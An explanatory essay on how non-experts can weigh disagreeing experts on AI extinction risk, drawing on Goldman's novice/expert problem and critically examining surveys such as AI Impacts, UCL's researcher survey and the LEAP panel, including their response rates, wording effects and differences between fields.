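# Expert views on AI risk by field, and how to weigh the motives of those who warn

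## How a non-expert can judge disagreeing experts

AI risk here means the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction. Some AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, while others put it close to zero. Those who warn of the risk and those who offer reassurance also accuse each other of acting out of self-interest. Most people who follow the dispute cannot check the technical arguments but still have to form some view.

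p(doom) is an informal term for a person's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. It has no fixed definition, so two people who both say 10% can be making different claims. One may mean the death of everyone by 2100, and the other a loss of control at any date. Most surveys ask about something close to extinction or disempowerment, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. If listeners cannot retrace the reasoning behind a p(doom), it is testimony, meaning they can believe it only on the speaker's word, whereas they can check the steps of an argument.

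In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), gave this old difficulty the form that philosophers now discuss, the novice/expert problem, in which someone must decide which of several disagreeing experts to trust but cannot assess their reasons directly. A scientist can check a colleague's claims against their own knowledge of the subject, but a novice has no opinions about the subject or does not trust them. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar outside checks exist for people who claim knowledge of a difficult subject.

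### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Comparing the experts' arguments is the most obvious way to judge between them, but also the hardest for a novice. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Often the novice also cannot tell how strongly they support the conclusion. Keith Raymond Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and Nonexpert Credibility*, calls direct evaluation of the content a "non-starter" for laypeople. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never answers in return, the novice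 cannot judge whether the answers are good. But the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first expert knows more, and so is more likely to be right.

But an audience can see only which expert seems to win an argument, not which one knows the truth. Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a German television debate of January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars do harm at levels around the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick-witted and appealed to common sense, arguing that smokers inhale vastly higher concentrations and do not drop dead within months. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann replied awkwardly, with numbers and references to countless studies. Both were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But only Wichmann had done research on nitrogen oxides, and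 the overwhelming majority of specialists shared his view. Goldman concedes that polish can mislead. This matters for AI because some of the best-known speakers have defended their positions for years, and someone with that much practice has a ready reply to most objections whether or not the position is true.

Agreement by other experts is easier to observe, since anyone can read a survey. Here the danger is copying. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks what a thousand such followers add to the guru's own word. The answer comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take some made-up numbers. An expert would come to believe a certain claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 3. Then a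 second expert agrees, and the ratio for the two together is

(0.6 × *a*) / (0.2 × *b*)

where *a* is the chance that the second expert agrees with the first when the claim is true, and *b* the chance of agreement when it is false. A blind follower agrees in either case, so *a* and *b* both equal 1 and the ratio stays at 3. It also stays at 3 for someone who goes along with the first expert 80% of the time regardless of the truth. The second opinion adds weight only if *a* is larger than *b*. With 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio doubles to 6.

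Another expert's agreement adds weight if that expert has done separate work on the question, or has tested the first expert's reasons against objections the first had not considered. A head count doesn't show who has done either. The journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) gives an example in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*. A survey in which most virologists favour a natural origin for COVID-19 is weaker evidence if the respondents are relying on a couple of leading researchers and have not examined the evidence themselves. The same doubt applies to AI researchers. A hundred people who took their p(doom) from the same few colleagues supply only a few opinions, whether the number is high or low. Goldman accepts that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

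Appraisals and credentials are the quickest evidence to look up. A doctorate, professorship or prize shows that established people in a field judged this person competent in its methods. Goldman therefore treats such marks as another form of agreement, and they have the same weaknesses. They can also become outdated. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, who made his name as a virologist and later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials are also weak evidence on questions at the edge of the field that awarded them, as Köhler's title was. Both camps in the dispute over AI risk include highly decorated scientists, so a novice can use credentials to rule out some of the people on a panel but will rarely be able to use them to choose between the rest.

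An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman argues that a novice may trust one expert more than a rival if the novice has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and nothing else to go on. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap does not by itself show how much comes from slanted judgement and how much from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win funding, because the colleagues whom a novice might consult have it too. How far a motive should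 lower belief in what a speaker says is less obvious than either camp in the AI dispute tends to assume.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because a novice may later be able to judge a statement that was once beyond them. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. A novice can recognise, without learning any astronomy, that a person who keeps getting such things right has some way of knowing that others lack. Success is stronger evidence when the question had many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine in thousands that works, because luck is then an unlikely explanation. If a proven expert trains others or vouches for them, a novice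 has some reason to trust them too.

A non-expert can mistake an expert's good record at one task for evidence of skill at another. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, uses the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work well, the customer can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy also observes that people with no idea how a large language model functions can easily see whether ChatGPT is working. So the public can verify that the engineers who built it are good at building such systems, but a working chatbot is weak evidence that they are good at predicting what far more capable systems will do to the world.

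An expert's professional title is also no substitute for a track record. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Moti Mizrahi cites experiments in which experts did no better than novices, or than chance, at tasks such as forecasting and diagnosis. Mizrahi infers that an expert's opinion is not evidence where the answer is unknown. That goes too far, because performance varies by field, and astronomers predict eclipses accurately. But the experiments are still a good reason to ask for an expert's record before accepting a forecast.

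### Why choosing between doctors is easier

A patient with two conflicting diagnoses can use most of this evidence. Both doctors need a licence to practise, other patients have had the same disease, and the treatment often works or fails within months. Doctors and navigators have been favourite examples of expertise since Socrates and Aristotle, but a Gresham College lecture (2024) pointed out that these examples suit a short emergency with one obvious kind of expert. In a crisis as long and complicated as the COVID-19 pandemic, it is much less clear how a doctor's expertise compares with a teacher's.

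Experts' judgments about AI risk are much harder to check than a doctor's. No AI catastrophe on the scale in question has happened, so forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from and no record of predicting them correctly. Feedback may also come too late, since no one would survive human extinction to check who had predicted it. Survival to 2050 would not refute a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then, since the same forecaster gave survival a 90% chance.

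AI risk also spans several fields. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but the answer also depends on how companies and governments behave, how quickly a technology spreads, and how well anyone can put numbers on unprecedented events. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack competence, and they generally advise listeners to discount such judgements. That advice is hard to follow when the boundaries between fields are unclear. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist does not settle whether he is trespassing. Almost everyone who speaks about AI risk is outside their own field on some part of the question.

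No body certifies expertise in AI risk. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as how likely the harm is, from secondary questions about what the evidence and arguments are and what prominent researchers think of them. Someone can know the whole literature on AI risk and still be badly wrong about the risk. Goldman's stricter definition of an expert excludes such a person because it also requires many true beliefs about the primary questions, and nobody can yet say who meets that requirement.

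This also limits the simplest advice, Grundmann's recommendation that laypeople first identify members of the scientific community and then follow the consensus among them. This works well for questions about nitrogen oxides and takes a few minutes online. For AI risk, it is unclear which community to consult, and the most likely candidates disagree among themselves.

### Whether a novice can use the evidence at all

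Levy's more general objection would apply to AI even if the field had a licensing board. In the 2024 paper, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Levy accepts that Goldman listed the right kinds of evidence and that people do use them, but argues that using them well in an ongoing dispute takes the expertise that a novice lacks.

Outsiders have trouble judging whether experts are independent enough. Scientists have to rely on each other's results, and the healthy amount of reliance differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics, so an outsider who hears one camp accuse the other of groupthink cannot tell whether the charge is fair. Interests are also hard to judge. The tobacco industry paid for a great deal of research, some of it on real but rare causes of lung cancer, and Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why that money corrupted when government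 grants do not. Track records can be disputed too. Researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. Levy adds that when a track record is clear enough for everyone to read, the dispute has usually ended already.

Levy concludes that the criteria only help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will use degrees to decide whom else to believe, while someone who trusts a dissident broadcaster will believe the guests the broadcaster introduces as experts. Telling them to check credentials leaves each relying on the source they already trusted.

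The best reply comes from Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, although they aimed it at *Bad Beliefs*, an earlier book of Levy's. They imagine a follower of a doomsday cult whose leader has predicted the date the world will end. The date passes, and the leader offers an explanation and a new date a year away. The follower cannot check the leader's astronomy, and the leader's outward marks of authority are unchanged. Even so, the follower can see that something is wrong and ought to stop deferring. Simpson and Handfield also argue that Levy's own remedy undermines the book's case. Levy wants societies to arrange their media and institutions so that reliable sources reach more people, but someone, often a non-specialist, has to decide which sources are reliable.

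In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) denied ever having recommended uncritical deference and conceded that non-experts can sometimes see that expert testimony is flawed. But Levy argued that they should be "very, very slow" to think so, and should never decide it without help from people with expertise, because wrongly believing you have caught an expert out feels the same as being right. Climate sceptics, for example, believe they have spotted an excuse made up after the fact in scientists' switch from "global warming" to "climate change".

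Levy's caution has the most force where a novice is tempted to overrule a consensus, and there is no consensus on AI risk. Listeners who stay with the voices they already trust could end up with a p(doom) near zero or well above 10%, depending on whom they trust, so existing trust seems a worse guide than imperfect evidence about the speakers. The cult example shows that some failures are visible from outside, but it depends on a prediction with a date, which many statements of p(doom) lack. Goldman also never required the novice to pick a winner. Giving one expert somewhat more credence than another is enough, and fairly weak evidence can justify a small shift.

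Four of Goldman's five kinds of evidence are worth examining for AI risk. The first is agreement, both in surveys of AI researchers and in comparisons between fields. The second is credentials, including who has studied the subject and who chose to study it. The third is the track record of past forecasts about AI. The fourth is interests, which get the most space because the two sides attack each other's motives. The fifth kind, the technical arguments, stays in the background because a reader who could judge them would not need the other four.

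## What surveys of AI researchers found

In the newest large survey of AI researchers, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run this survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. In the previous round, in October 2023, the median was 5%.

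The median doubled, but concern among researchers probably grew by less than that over those fourteen months. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. In 2024, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and pooling the 2023 answers in the same way gives about 47%. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

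The spread of the answers matters more than the median to a novice who hopes to learn from agreement among experts. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, with some answering 100%. The median of 10% is therefore a poor description of what most AI researchers think.

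These answers are also two years old, and the newer polls are small. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is too small to show whether opinion has changed much since 2024.

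*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), seems to contradict all this. In mid-2024 the team asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk, the team's label for fears that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. The team presents the 3.4% figure as a corrective to what it sees as a focus on speculative, long-term dangers. Timing cannot explain the contrast, because the UCL survey ran between the last two AI Impacts rounds.

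### How one researcher can give both answers

AI Impacts asked for a probability, while the UCL team asked for a top worry. Suppose a computer-vision researcher, Ana, fills in both surveys. In one AI Impacts question, she has to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. She gives 20% to "extremely good", 40% to "on balance good", 20% to "more or less neutral", 10% to "on balance bad" and 10% to "extremely bad" (the survey's example is human extinction).

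Ana thus thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a bad one, 60% against 20%. She tells the UCL team that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. She names fake videos ruining elections as her biggest worry because she already sees such videos every week. AI Impacts would count her among the researchers who give at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction, while the UCL team would count her among the 87% who are positive about AI and the nearly 97% who did not name existential risk.

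*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. In the survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those respondents, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, and the answers look much like UCL's. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same about the manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%.

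The 3.4% figure excludes some closely related answers. The UCL team sorted the written replies into about fifty categories and counted "alignment and control", meaning worries about keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, separately at 4.0%. Worries about superintelligent or sentient systems made up 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety 1.6%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. The five categories total 12%, which is an upper limit because one reply could fall into up to three categories. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe, such as one caused by engineered viruses, may also be among the 10.6% who named malicious use. But even 12% would leave a large majority whose main worry is something else.

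The two answers are compatible, but there is some tension between them. A 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 800 million deaths in expectation, so we might expect someone who took that number at face value to name extinction first. But people often worry most about harms that are close and likely, and Ana may think she can do something about fake videos but not about extinction. Her 10% may also have been only a rough guess, given during a survey that took about 16 minutes. Nobody can tell from the published results which explanation is most common, but the possibility that people guessed is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact percentages.

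The UCL result shows where extinction ranks among researchers' worries, but not how likely they think it is. The share naming extinction could be 3.4% whether the other researchers thought it had a 20% chance or no chance at all. Measuring how likely researchers think it is requires surveys that ask for a probability.

### Who answered, and who did not

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to write to everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). The UCL team sampled people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The UCL sample is broader because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects, while the AI Impacts sample consists more of people who develop AI methods. These sampling choices may explain some of the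 difference between the two surveys' results.

| Survey | Invitations | Opened, started or replied | Answers analysed | Analysed, as share of invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 18,459 | 3,270 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 | 4,260 | 4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 1,580 | 8% |

The 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished it, and the team analysed the 4,260 of them who had ticked the consent box, or about 4% of those invited. The 8% response rate for the latest AI Impacts round is a little too low, because AI Impacts removed several hundred respondents it had invited by mistake, while the count of invitations must still include many more such people who never replied. The rate before those respondents were removed was 10%.

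A low response rate does harm only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Survey researchers call the resulting distortion non-response bias. In the 2023 round, 47% of those who got the most general extinction question answered 10% or more. Suppose that only 20% of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have done so. With a response rate of 15%, the true share among everyone invited would be

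0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 24%

or about half of what the survey found. Nothing in the answers themselves could reveal the error.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports on an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The audience was not made up of AI researchers, and the question differed slightly, but much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to come and hear about the subject.

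AI Impacts took several steps to keep its sample from being skewed toward people with a particular interest in the subject. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. It first tested payment on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The reasoning is that payment attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts also sent at least four reminders. The UCL team paid nothing and sent two.

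Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations replied 69% as often as the average invited person, and people in Asia 84% as often. Most of these traits had little connection with people's answers. The most important exception is Asia. Respondents who had studied there gave higher probabilities of extinction, so the lower response rate in Asia would have reduced the overall estimate slightly.

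A check of this kind cannot detect a difference of opinion between two people of the same age, employer and country. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that they are too few to move the median. Only 10.3% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about the matter gave the same median of 5%. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so people did not leave when they saw the questions about extinction.

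Grace has less evidence about people who didn't take part because they disapprove of the survey. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from research like this, such as diverting attention from present problems to long-term risks. Twelve people are far too few to show how common that objection is.

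Together, these checks make it unlikely that a few especially worried respondents produced the 5% median, but they cannot show that the share answering 10% or more is accurate to within a few percentage points. The UCL team reports no comparable checks and acknowledges that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers.

Surveys of AI researchers also leave out people who never joined the field, no matter which researchers are invited. This can produce a selection effect, which is a pattern in a group's opinions that comes from who joined it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this may give too much weight to people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

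### Objections to the extinction questions

AI Impacts used three versions of its question about extinction in 2023 and gave each respondent one of them at random. The differences between them are small:

| What the question asked about | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 51% |
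| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 41% |

The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the narrower question should still have produced visibly lower numbers. Respondents evidently did not list the possible causes and add up their probabilities.

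Wording affects the same researchers' date forecasts much more. In the 2023 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, and they count such wording effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has criticised the survey for asking many questions from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The article also links the survey to effective altruism, a movement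 that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say its interest in that threat distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Dietterich is right that the question Ana answered begins with that assumption. The three extinction questions do not, and on those, 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 38% on the question with the assumption. So the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results.

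The broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously, has better support in the survey's data. When the survey gave extinction as an example of one of five possible outcomes, respondents assigned that outcome an average probability of 9%. When the general question asked only about extinction or disempowerment, the average was 16.2%. The median was 5% both times, which suggests that the way of asking mostly affected people who already gave high answers. The median is therefore more trustworthy than the average.

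O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that its questions leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The last point is overstated, since AI Impacts also asked about misinformation, inequality, authoritarian control and other harms, and let respondents add their own. The point about privileged access is stronger, and Levy's example of the car mechanic supports it.

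Grace mostly agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but defends them on two narrower grounds. In her replies for AI Impacts, she argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. She also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

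Grace also considers whether people who write 5% mean a much smaller number. In one experiment by other researchers, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts this explains her results, because a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1. Many others wrote 10% or 50%, which are harder to read as tiny probabilities. Her argument is persuasive for the median, though nobody has shown such examples to the AI researchers in her survey.

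Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2023 survey, and both also fund work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Grace answers the suspicion that she might want to please them by saying she would gain little, because money for this kind of survey has been easy to find. Much of the money also went to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy the funders.

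That reply works fairly well against the charge of slanted results. AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, so critics can recalculate the medians themselves. The reply works less well against the UCL team's complaint about the choice of questions, because an organisation that cares about extinction will ask about it, and journalists will then report the answers. The same holds for the UCL team, which studies how societies govern new technologies and asked about harms that people already discuss, though both groups learned something true about the subjects that interested them.

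Grace herself acknowledges that the survey question covers both extinction and disempowerment, and that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote comments about disasters other than extinction. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines saying that AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction.

### Divisions among AI researchers

The surveys show very little difference between industry and university researchers' views on extinction. If employers shaped those views, the difference should be larger. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both groups had a median of 5%. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7% of them named hype as their top worry, compared with 4% in universities and research organisations. Company researchers also worried slightly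 more about jobs.

But "industry" covers everything from small software companies to the few firms that build the most capable models. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underweights researchers at those leading firms, because they have been publishing less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. So neither survey reveals much about opinion inside the companies whose employees and executives have been prominent in the public debate.

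The region where respondents had studied made more difference. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment in 2023, twice the figure for those who had studied in Europe or North America. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task about eleven years sooner. But they gave a median of 15% to extremely good outcomes, compared with 10% among those who had studied in North America, so they seem to expect AI to have larger effects in both directions.

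Women in the AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts checked was a woman, so this difference has little effect on the survey's overall figures. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry.

There is only weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that senior researchers are calmer about AI risk than their younger colleagues. In 2023, 58% of all survey respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 55% of those who had started a doctorate by 2003. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field.

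The UCL team found a sharper division over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Of its respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Those who did not think AGI inevitable more often cited hype, at 10% against 2%. This suggests that some of the disagreement about danger is about how capable AI will become, because people who doubt AGI will arrive have little reason to fear it.

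O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who saw AGI as inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. When respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey were asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72% saying more is needed.

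### Researchers compared with the public

AI researchers are more hopeful about the technology than the public is. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Both groups wanted more regulation. The UCL team found a similar gap when it compared its results with a 2023 British government survey. Among researchers, 9% thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public.

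Researchers and the British public differ less about what could go wrong. Both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Even so, 55% of researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

Many AI scientists who see high benefits in AI also see high risks. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, the largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were plainly positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public.

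## How forecasts compare across fields

Separate surveys cannot settle whether economists worry less about AI than computer scientists do, because wording alone can change the answers greatly, as it did when AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. A fair comparison requires asking every field the same question at about the same time. In the few studies that do this, people in different fields expect AI to progress at about the same pace. There is less evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. It suggests that a person's community predicts their estimate better than their academic field does, though nobody has tested this properly.

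### Fields agree on how fast AI will progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of experts, known as LEAP, roughly once a month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they recruited the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and drew up lists in four areas. The computer scientists were highly cited or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists included people who had written well-cited work on AI and technology, members of a panel of leading American economists, and attendees of conferences on the economics of AI. The industry staff had contributed to leading models or worked for well-funded AI companies, and the policy researchers worked at institutions such as Brookings and RAND. Murphy and colleagues also invited people from TIME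 magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

The lists came to about 4,000 names, and fewer than one in ten of those people took part. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff and 68 economists. The panel also included 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as the AI Impacts survey took.

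Murphy and colleagues compared four fields, in six pairs, on 68 forecasts about AI progress and its impact, such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist by 2030. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Even if the fields did not differ at all, about 20 comparisons should have passed that test by chance. A few of the 32 differences may therefore be real, but no field was consistently more bullish than the others. This counts against the popular idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than AI company employees.

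Most of the fields had only about 70 people, so a single comparison can easily miss a modest difference. A randomly chosen expert forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If fields differed from each other by that much, roughly a third of the comparisons between them would have been statistically significant. Only 8% were, so the typical gap between fields is probably smaller than the gap between experts and the public.

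People within each field disagreed a great deal. Asked how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs that AI helped discover, a quarter of the experts said half or more and another quarter said a tenth or less. Unlike most of the panel, the heads of the leading AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which set them apart from all four fields. A chief executive's prediction is therefore a poor guide to what people in the industry think, although LEAP's evidence on this is also limited, because staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

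All 68 forecasts were about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will change society. None covered the chance of a catastrophe, so the agreement between fields may not extend to it.

### The misworded scenario question

In one survey, LEAP described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The November 2025 paper originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

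LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), comparing it to an election. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

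The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what a careful respondent should have answered. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it really is, and 20% to call it rapid even if it isn't. Her best forecast of the share is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

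and anyone who reads this as her probability of rapid progress overstates it by 14 percentage points. Many panellists probably did no such sum and simply gave their own probability. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question. Nobody can now tell which question the 23% answers.

The Institute corrected the paper by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The question is worded oddly because the Institute wants to reward accurate forecasts, and counting panellists' votes in 2030 is its only agreed way to decide whether progress was rapid. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the paper's other results. These include the agreement between fields, which rests on many questions besides this one.

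Bouchard also complained that LEAP offered no scenario in which AI stalls. Even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the LEAP researchers replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Software agents have improved so much since then that the complaint now applies more to the scenario's assumptions about robots than to those about programming. It still matters for the newer results on catastrophe, because an answer that assumes "slow" progress does not show how much risk experts see if AI stops improving.

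### Where economists and AI experts part

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study of the American economy, used the same three scenarios but asked for probabilities. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour, but only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it.

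Again the groups largely agreed about progress. All of them rated the rapid scenario the least likely, with economists giving it 14% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. They also agreed about annual growth up to 2030, with every group's median at 2.4% or 2.5%.

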